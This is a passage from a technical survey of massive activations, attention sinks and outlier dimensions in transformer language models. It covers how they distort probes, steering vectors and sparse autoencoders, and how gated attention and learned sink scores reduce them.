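Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations over several layers, and the compression disappeared completely only when all of those layers' contributions were removed. The link to sinks is less reliable, because in some models the sinks survived even though the entropy rose. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently. All its token vectors start out long, and the model then shortens every one except the first.

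One long row is enough to produce low entropy, whatever the other rows look like, so low entropy does not show that the ordinary tokens are compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use compression to explain why the middle layers work best for tasks such as classification and retrieval, but their explanation requires the ordinary tokens to occupy few directions. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would test whether they do.

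### The same hidden states give different results at different lengths

A longer text adds rows to the table, while the first token stays one row. If the first token is $r$ times as long as each of $T$ others, its share of the total squared length is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2+T}$$

The leading direction accounts for at least this much. The last column of the table below gives the cosine similarity between the averages of two unrelated texts, calculated from the earlier formula with $\rho=0.5$.

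| Other tokens | Squared-length share, $r=100$ | Squared-length share, $r=1{,}000$ | Similarity of averages, $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 128 | 99% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 91% | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 71% | 99.6% | 0.002 |
| 131,072 | 7% | 88% | below 0.001 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.9% | 49% | below 0.001 |

With $r=100$, the first token's share falls from 71% to 0.9% as the context grows from 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens, even though adding text doesn't change earlier hidden states. A researcher who measured entropy at both lengths could easily conclude that the model uses more directions in long contexts, when only the number of ordinary tokens has changed.

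As a text gets longer, the first token stops dominating the average much sooner than it stops dominating the principal components. With $r=100$, the ordinary tokens outweigh the first token in an average after about 200 tokens, but they outweigh it in squared length, which principal components depend on, only after 10,000. A text of a few thousand tokens can therefore have an average that mostly reflects the ordinary tokens and still have a first principal component that mostly reflects the first token.

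$p_1$ may still be large when the first token's share of the squared length is small, because ordinary tokens may also lie along the same direction. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the other tokens' normalized hidden states become more similar to the sink token's in deeper layers. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the leading direction would still hold at least 11% of the squared length at a million tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the ordinary tokens' contribution along this direction is small compared with the first token's in their short texts, but it could be larger in long ones.

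### Checks for these distortions

Four checks follow from the arithmetic, and they do different things for the two kinds of large value:

| Check | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Report results with and without sink tokens | Little change | Removes them |
| Use each coordinate's median instead of its mean | Keeps them visible | Ignores them if they are rare |
| Standardize each coordinate | Gives all coordinates equal weight | Limits them, with a side effect |
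| Compare texts of equal length | No effect | Keeps their share comparable |

Some models have sinks besides the first token, so it is safer to exclude every token whose hidden state has an unusually large norm.

Standardizing can hide ordinary variation in a coordinate because one huge value inflates the standard deviation. In LLaMA2-7B, one value of 2,557 among 4,096 tokens gives coordinate 1415 a standard deviation of about 40. After standardizing, ordinary values that differ by a few tenths end up within about 0.02 of each other, so the coordinate hardly distinguishes the tokens after the first. Leaving out the sink tokens before calculating the mean and standard deviation avoids this.

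*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a related method. It deletes the five coordinates with the highest variance and cuts every text to 128 tokens before comparing hidden states from clean and altered texts. Deleting by variance should also remove the coordinates with massive activations, because a value of 2,557 at one of 128 tokens produces a variance of about 51,000. But five deletions may be too few for a model such as LLaMA2-13B, which has 25 outlier dimensions by the 2022 definition. Parupudi's results show that the leading directions sometimes carry useful information, so the uncorrected result is worth reporting next to the corrected one.

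## Do they corrupt probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders?

Massive activations and outlier dimensions rarely destroy the information in a hidden state, but they can prevent a fitted readout from recovering it. A linear probe may train badly or respond to a text's length instead of its meaning, and a steering vector built from averages can also reflect length instead of meaning. Sparse autoencoders are affected most, because their usual quality score mainly measures how well they reproduce the massive activations.

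### When a linear probe is safe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, for instance to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose that one coordinate is 1,000 times larger than the rest. If a researcher divides it by 1,000, a probe with a weight 1,000 times larger gives exactly the same score for every text. Standardizing doesn't change what a probe can express either, because the weights and the constant $b$ can absorb the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

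$$w_i x_i = (w_i\sigma_i)\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + w_i\mu_i$$

A probe trained to its best fit with no penalty on its weights makes the same predictions however each coordinate is scaled, because its weights compensate. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. The result for probes requires a single best fit. With fewer training examples than coordinates, many probes fit perfectly, and the scale affects which one training finds.

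### Weight penalties and slow training

Most researchers penalize large weights, usually by adding $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss. A coordinate that varies by 0.2 needs a weight of 5 to move the score by 1, which adds $25\lambda$ to the loss. A coordinate that varies by 50 needs a weight of only 0.02, which adds $0.0004\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours large coordinates even when smaller ones predict the label better.

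Large coordinates also slow down training. With a squared-error loss and uncorrelated coordinates, gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the ratio of the largest mean square to the smallest. In LLaMA2-7B, on 128-token texts, the first token alone gives coordinate 1415 a mean square of about 51,000. An ordinary coordinate of size 0.2 has a mean square of 0.04, so the ratio is more than a million. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight reduce this problem.

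*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports a direct test of probes on two Qwen models with one billion parameters each. The standard model had activations of up to 17,536, while the other had output gates that kept every activation below 400. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer's hidden states, using texts of at most 128 tokens. After one pass through the data, the probes on layers 8 to 28 of the standard model did worse than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The probes on the gated model did far better.

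Standardizing the coordinates closed most of this gap. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17 but vanished when the researchers left out the first token. Longer training with smaller steps also largely closed it, even with the first token included. The standard model's hidden states therefore contained about as much linearly readable information as the gated model's, and the first probes had failed because they were hard to train.

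The first token still stands out after standardizing. If one value among $T$ tokens is far larger than all the others, standardizing turns it into about $\sqrt{T-1}$, however large it was. The result is about 11 for a text of 128 tokens and 316 for one of 100,000, so a single sink token stands out more in a longer text.

### Sink tokens in the training data

Some probes are trained on individual tokens, each labelled with the class of its text. If all texts begin with the same marker, the first hidden state is identical in both classes, so it contains no information about the label, but it can still dominate the fit. A weight of 0.01 on a coordinate with a massive activation of 2,500 adds 25 to the first token's score, but only 0.002 to the score of a token with an ordinary value of 0.2. Unless another massive coordinate offsets this effect, training pushes the weight towards zero, and the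 probe can't use whatever the coordinate encodes at ordinary tokens.

A probe can also fail on new texts after fitting its training data well. If a coordinate with weight $w$ shifts by $\delta$, the score changes by $w\delta$. With a weight of 0.05, a shift of 20 raises the score by 1, which raises a predicted probability of 50% to 73%. The risk is greatest when the coordinate was nearly constant in training, because the constant $b$ then absorbed its contribution and the data hardly constrained its weight.

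### How text length becomes a false signal

Averaging hidden states over a text can create such a shift. Suppose the first token has a massive activation of 2,500 in one coordinate and the other tokens are close to zero there. The average for a text of $n$ tokens is then about $2500/n$, which is 125 for 20 tokens and 12.5 for 200. If one class consists of 20-token texts and the other of 200-token texts, the class means differ by about 112.5 in that coordinate because of text length alone.

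This false component easily swamps the real difference. If the classes also differ in content by a vector of length 2 in the other coordinates, the measured difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the real one. Used as a probe with its threshold halfway between the class means, the measured difference would mostly sort texts by whether they have more or fewer than 36 tokens. Even if the classes average 100 and 110 tokens, the false component is 2.3, larger than the difference in content. This component cancels if the classes have the same lengths and the same first hidden state.

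The same subtraction can produce a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. An ordinary hidden state in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 26. Adding 112.5 to one of its coordinates would raise the length to about 115. The next normalization would shrink the other coordinates to less than a quarter of their usual size, making every steered token resemble a sink token.

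A steering vector can have the wrong strength even when its direction is right. If a researcher sets the strength as a fraction of the average hidden-state norm in a 20-token text, the first token raises that average from 26 to about 173, which makes the steering vector nearly seven times too long.

### Reading only the last token

Researchers usually take steering vectors from the last token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common method. A researcher runs pairs of contrasting prompts, subtracts one last-token hidden state from the other, averages the differences over all pairs, and adds the result at every token the model generates. The calculation doesn't include the first token's huge value, so the prompts' lengths can't produce the false component of 112.5.

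Models with sinks at punctuation are an exception. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period of a text has massive activations, so the last token of a one-sentence prompt such as "Paris is in France." may be a sink. If only one prompt in each pair ends with a period, the difference between their activations again contains a huge false component.

Reading the last token doesn't avoid outlier dimensions, because they are large at nearly every token. An outlier dimension cancels if it has the same value in both classes, but leaves an error if it varies from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the prompts vary independently, the average difference over $N$ pairs is typically off by $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$. With $\sigma=20$ and 100 pairs, that is 2.8, again more than the content difference in the example.

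*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to combine tokens and finds that probes using only the last token do consistently badly. The best probes averaged over all tokens, either equally or with learned weights. That average includes any sink tokens, so these probes need protection from them.

### Long contexts

No published experiment seems to test probes or steering vectors on long contexts while isolating the effect of sink tokens or outlier dimensions. The nearest evidence is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

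The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions instead of averaging over tokens, so a short harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. It generalized better to long prompts than probes that average, which suggests that averaging dilutes the harmful passage.

Sink tokens could cause a similar failure. For example, if an averaging probe is trained on 200-token texts and has a weight of 0.1 on a coordinate where the first token has a massive activation of 2,500, that token adds 1.25 to every training score. The constant $b$ offsets this. At 100,000 tokens, the first token adds almost nothing, so the score falls by about 1.25, and a text that would have been rated 50% likely to be harmful is rated 22%. MultiMax would avoid this too, because a maximum doesn't shrink as a text gets longer. Running the same averaging probe with and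 without high-norm tokens would separate the two causes.

### What massive activations do to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, each direction $d_j$ has length one, and most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a recognizable concept. They judge an SAE by how much of the variance it explains, and a feature by how much the model's loss rises when they remove it.

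Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that massive activations distort both measures, using ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained SAEs on middle-layer hidden states from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, split into pieces of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates and could use at most 64 of them per token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

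In these layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance, held between 70% and 99.9% of all variance. If $p$ is its share, the total unexplained fraction is a weighted average:

$$E_{\text{total}} = p\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so $E_{\text{rest}}\approx E_{\text{total}}/(1-p)$. In Qwen2.5-7B, $p$ is 99.888%, so the relative error outside PC1 is about 890 times the reported error. That model's SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1.

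PC1 also fills the list of most important features with accidents of training. Suppose that a hidden state is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the direction of PC1. A single feature along $v$ reproduces it exactly, but so do two features that lean to either side of $v$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

The direction $u$ can be anything perpendicular to $v$, so there are infinitely many such pairs, and all of them serve equally well in an SAE that limits only the number of active features. Removing one feature of a pair leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ along $v$ and $a^2\tan^2\theta/4$ along $u$. The error along $u$ can be very large because nothing cancels the remaining feature's component in that direction. Both features therefore look important, although $u$ is arbitrary.

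Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another training run produced a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47% of all features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important were. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, which supports the cancellation account.

The problem depends on the training objective. The leaning pair's coefficients must add up to $a/\cos\theta$, while the single aligned feature needs a coefficient of only $a$, so penalising the sum of coefficients favours the aligned feature. Such a penalty raised sharing among GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

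### Bypassing the first principal component

The main remedy that Delisle and Tan propose is to take PC1 out before the SAE and put it back afterwards. With $\mu$ as the mean hidden state, the SAE receives

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v$$

and its output gets the removed part and the mean back. The language model keeps its massive activations, and the SAE can use its features for everything else. All figures in the table are percentages, and "error" means unexplained variance.

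| Model | PC1 share | Total error, standard | Error outside PC1, standard | Error outside PC1, bypass | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
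| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 | 24.3 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The bypass makes the top features far more reproducible wherever PC1 dominates, but it improves reconstruction substantially only in Qwen2.5-7B. At tokens with very large norms, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B all used about 63 of their 64 features for PC1. At ordinary tokens, the Qwen SAE still used 27 for it and the other two no more than 3, which probably explains why Qwen gains so much more. Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement with only 63 features plus PC1, so the extra number for PC1 isn't the reason.

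Replacing Qwen's hidden states with the standard SAE's reconstructions raised its loss by 0.115. With the bypass, the increase was 0.065, which is 44% smaller. In the other eight models, the bypass made the increase between 0.6% and 11% smaller.

In an experiment close to steering, Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. This never worked with the standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B, but with the bypass it worked in 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, whose top features were already reproducible, it worked in 64% to 65% of cases with or without the bypass. Automatic descriptions of the top features predicted the features' activity better with the bypass in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

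### Probing with and without the first principal component

The bypass hardly matters for probes. Delisle and Tan tested this on four classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), sentiment in product reviews (Amazon Polarity) and emotions in short messages (Emotion). They averaged SAE features over up to 64 tokens, chose the 20 most informative ones and trained a logistic probe on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the standard SAE, then for the bypass:

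| Model | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon Polarity | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.8 / 79.2 | 80.8 / 80.6 | 79.6 / 80.2 | 59.4 / 59.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 85.7 / 85.4 | 80.6 / 83.8 | 86.6 / 87.0 | 62.1 / 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8 / 90.1 | 77.4 / 77.0 | 88.8 / 89.8 | 62.7 / 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.7 / 88.2 | 83.2 / 81.5 | 85.1 / 86.8 | 59.8 / 60.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.2 / 90.0 | 79.2 / 80.2 | 89.6 / 89.8 | 59.2 / 60.3 |

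Averaged over the tasks, the difference was under one percentage point in each of eight models and clearly distinguishable from zero only in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B. Selecting a probe's features using labelled data can leave out the unstable ones, which a ranking by importance puts at the top.

They also trained probes directly on the averaged hidden states. Removing PC1 changed the mean accuracy by at most 0.17 points in any model. With PC1 as the only input, accuracy was 38% to 40%, barely above the roughly 35% expected from random guessing. For these tasks, PC1 holds nearly all the variance but almost no useful information, and it doesn't harm a carefully trained probe. But these were favourable conditions, with short texts and a weight penalty tuned on the training data.

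For other targets, removing PC1 discards information. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on the full hidden state explained 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, but only 19% after PC1 was removed. In Gemma-2-9B, the explained variation in a token's position fell from 97% to 68%. PC1 separates sink tokens from the rest, so it probably helps predict quantities that take unusual values at the first token. But for the uncertainty of Llama's next-token prediction, removing PC1 improved the fit, raising the explained variation from 62% to 78%.

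### How an SAE's score changes with text length

One of the study's side experiments bears directly on longer contexts. Delisle and Tan evaluated an SAE that other researchers had released for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths:

| Tokens per text | PC1 share | Total error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

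The total error grew fivefold, while the error outside PC1 fell slightly, so the SAE didn't get worse on longer texts. The total grew because longer texts contain a smaller proportion of sink tokens, which are easy to reconstruct. The comparison is imperfect because the longest texts were several documents joined together. The share of PC1 may also fall more slowly in models with many secondary sinks.

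### Outlier dimensions can hold the answer

Deleting large coordinates is riskier when they are outlier dimensions. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight small models further on five yes-or-no language tasks, a step known as fine-tuning. They then tried to solve each task with nothing but a threshold on the single coordinate with the highest variance. The table gives mean accuracy over the five tasks:

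| Model | Full model | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates does almost as well as the whole model, but the result varies by task and model. In Pythia-410M, one coordinate matched the full model's 91.4% accuracy on a question-answering task but scored 47.7% on a test of logical entailment, where guessing would score 50%. In BERT, the largest outlier dimension did badly on the question-answering task, while the fifth largest lost less than 1% of the full model's accuracy.

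The experiment used fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning may write the answer into whichever coordinates already vary most. The experiment therefore doesn't show that outlier dimensions hold such answers in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions do matter for next-token prediction in models without fine-tuning, although zeroing the four in OPT-13B lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Rescaling an outlier dimension is safer than zeroing it because rescaling always preserves its information.

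### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in what they cost and in which of the two problems they solve:

| Remedy | Cost | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop sink tokens | Almost none | Removes them | No effect |
| Standardize each coordinate | One pass over the data | Limits them | Equalizes their scale |
| Project out a component | One principal component analysis | Removes most of them | Only if they lie along it |
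| Bypass a component | Training a new SAE | Keeps them out of the SAE | Only if they lie along it |

Dropping sink tokens works only if the researcher finds them all. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, and both of these models have very large hidden states at other tokens too. Choosing which tokens to drop by their norm is more reliable. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, excluding tokens with a norm more than five times the median removed 0.8% of tokens and cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

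However, an SAE trained without sink tokens can't reconstruct them. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting its reconstructions at every token gave a loss of 2.87, compared with 2.50 for the standard SAE and 2.47 for the bypass. Such an SAE is suitable for studying ordinary tokens, but its reconstructions shouldn't replace the hidden states of sink tokens.

As with outlier dimensions, projecting out PC1 is safe only on a copy of the hidden states. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 part with its average inside the running model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The bypass avoids this damage because it restores PC1 before the model continues.

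An existing SAE doesn't need retraining if the goal is only a reliable list of important features. Between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features had a squared cosine similarity with PC1 of at least 0.01. With those left out, 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features were shared between runs, about as many as with the bypass.

For a linear probe, the easiest way to deal with both problems is to drop high-norm tokens first and then standardize. Neither step deletes a coordinate, so the probe can still use a signal like the one Rudman and colleagues found.

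## Can models be built without them, and do they handle long contexts better?

Researchers have trained language models with few attention sinks, with no massive activations, or with little of either, and these models predict text about as well as standard ones. The most effective change is gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a factor computed from the current token. The evidence that gated attention helps with long contexts comes mostly from one comparison, which doesn't show whether losing the sink caused the improvement.

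### Removing massive activations but keeping the sinks

Normalization gives massive activations much of their effect, because it turns the sink token's hidden state into a nearly constant vector. To find out whether sinks depend on this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with four kinds of normalization:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
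| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The second model normalizes each block's output before adding it to the hidden state. Without learned constants, one block could add at most 64 to any of the 4,096 coordinates. A coordinate still reaches 520, so either at least nine blocks add to it or the learned constants let a single block add more than 64.

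The third model has no massive activations by the 2024 criterion, which requires a value above 100. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models create massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason for their absence is that the value vectors in this design come from a hidden state that the model hasn't rescaled. A token with massive activations would therefore also have very large value vectors, and a sink needs small ones.

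DynamicTanh passes each coordinate separately through a bounded S-shaped curve. It doesn't divide by the vector's length, so a huge value can't shrink the other coordinates towards zero. Yet the model that uses it has the highest sink ratio of the four, and its sink is the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its key may be regular enough to attract attention without any huge values.

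Models can also have massive activations with few sinks. The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues scored only on later positions had few sinks in short texts but activations of up to 42,365.

Changing the feed-forward blocks removes neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Models with an ungated block, a single linear layer or only attention layers had sink ratios of 59% to 74% and largest activations between 637 and 3,369. Shrinking each attention head from 128 coordinates to 8 cuts the sink ratio to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291, but it also makes the model worse, raising perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that a small head has too few coordinates to separate the sink's key from the others.

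### Gated attention

A gate lets a head produce a small output directly, so it no longer needs a sink for that. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 versions of this idea at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their basic formula is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the output of the heads, $X$ is the current token's normalized hidden state, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives a factor between 0 and 1. A factor near zero reduces the head's output for that token to almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights.

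They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens. The position of the gate mattered:

| What the gate multiplies | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard model) | 6.026 |
| Queries | 5.981 |
| Keys | 6.016 |
| Values | 5.820 |
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | 5.761 |
| Attention output, after the output matrix | 6.017 |

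The best version has a separate factor for every coordinate of every head, which adds 201 million parameters. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowers perplexity only to 5.953. A version with one factor per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowers perplexity to 5.792. Gating adds less than 2% to the running time.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how different gates affect sinks and massive activations. "Mean largest value" is the largest value in each layer's hidden states, averaged over layers, so the largest value in a single layer can be higher.

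| Gate | Average factor | Attention to first token | Mean largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head outputs, one factor per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head outputs, one factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head outputs, factors shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
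| Head outputs, fixed factors | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head outputs, factors between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

In one layer of the standard model, the first token received 83% of the attention. With the gate it received 4%.

The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, the gate responds to the current token, and it can close almost completely. A gate on the values fails the second condition because it responds to the earlier token that each value belongs to, so a head can't use it to block its output for one query and allow it for the next. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their figures the share drops by about a third. The gate also cuts the mean largest activation to 125, so this is another model with clear sinks and hardly any massive activations.

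Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models, although they counted heads with a sink instead of averaging attention:

| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the hidden state, per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the hidden state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
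| From the hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's input vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Fixed gates roughly halve the largest value but leave most of the sinks. Even a gate that responds to the token's identity isn't enough to remove them, because the need for a sink depends on what the model has computed from the preceding text, which the token's input vector doesn't contain.

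The gate seems to do the sink's job of keeping attention outputs small. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the entries in the attention output had an average size of 0.71 before gating and 0.05 after. The standard model's average was also close to 0.05. The gated model therefore computes much larger outputs and then shrinks them to about the size that a standard model reaches by attending to a token with a small value vector. This fits the do-nothing explanation of sinks well.

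### Why gated models predict slightly better

The lower perplexity in the Qwen experiments doesn't come mainly from losing the sink. A gate restricted to factors between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost untouched but achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, achieved about two thirds of the best gate's improvement.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by the gate's position. A head multiplies hidden states by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. With nothing nonlinear between them, the two are equivalent to a single matrix, which has a low rank because a head has far fewer coordinates than the hidden state. Any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more than that single matrix can. A gate after the output matrix isn't between the two, which would explain why it barely helps.

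The improvement is small elsewhere. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the best gate lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a gated model with 16 billion parameters. In a comparison after 200 billion training tokens, the gate raised its average benchmark score from 49.86 to 50.33.

Gates also make training more stable. At a high learning rate, a standard 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters diverged, while the gated version reached its best perplexity. The gated version has smaller massive activations, but huge values in the hidden state can't be the only cause of the instability. Training still failed when Qiu and colleagues limited every block's output to 300 or 100.

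### Gated attention on long texts

For the long-text comparison, Qiu and colleagues used models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in texts of 4,096. They slowed the rotation in the rotary encoding and trained for another 80 billion tokens on texts of 32,000. They then applied YaRN, which changes the rotary encoding again, to stretch the range to 128,000 tokens without further training. The table gives scores on the RULER tasks:

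| Text length | Standard | Gated | Standard, with YaRN | Gated, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

The gated model leads by 27 points at 128,000 tokens. But before YaRN, the two models were level at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts they had trained on, so a sink does no visible harm at that length.

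The gap between the models appears when YaRN changes the position encoding, even at lengths both models already handled well. At 32,000 tokens, YaRN lowers the standard model's score by 42 points and the gated model's by 7. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the standard model loses 17% of its remaining score and the gated model loses 19%. So the gated model handles a change of position encoding it wasn't trained on much better, but there is little evidence here that it handles length itself better.

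Better general ability can't explain the gap, because the models performed equally well at 32,000 tokens before the change. Dilution of the sink's attention in longer texts can't explain it either, because a text of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens is equally long with and without YaRN.

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that a standard model relies on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink can't adapt when the encoding changes without training. A gate depends on the current hidden state, so the change affects it less directly. This fits the geometric account of Wertheimer and colleagues, in which the sink works only if rotation keeps ordinary keys and queries apart. Qiu and colleagues say they have no rigorous theory for their hypothesis.

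The gate could also help for a reason unrelated to the sink. If the new encoding makes a head attend to the wrong tokens, a closed gate keeps that head's output out of the hidden state, even in a model that has a sink. Running the same test on gated models that keep their sinks would separate the two explanations. The versions with shared factors or with gates on the values would suit this test because their perplexities are close to those of the best gates and they still give the first token about 30% of the attention. If they handle YaRN as well as the sink-free model does, the absence of a sink isn't the reason. Qiu and colleagues didn't include these versions in the RULER test.

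### Learned sink scores

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models take another route and add a learned number $b_h$ for each head to the softmax:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{i\le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

where $s_{t,j}$ is the attention score between tokens $t$ and $j$. If $b_h = 0$, this is softmax-off-by-one. If $b_h$ is a very large negative number, it is ordinary softmax. The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so it contributes nothing to the output.

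The formula is also a kind of gate. If $o_t$ is the output that the head would have with ordinary softmax, then its actual output is

$$o'_t = \sigma\Big(\ln\sum_{i\le t} e^{s_{t,i}} - b_h\Big)\, o_t$$

The head's output is close to zero when all its scores are far below $b_h$ and almost unreduced when at least one is far above it. Unlike a fixed gate, this factor changes from token to token because the scores depend on the query. The factor requires only one parameter per head.

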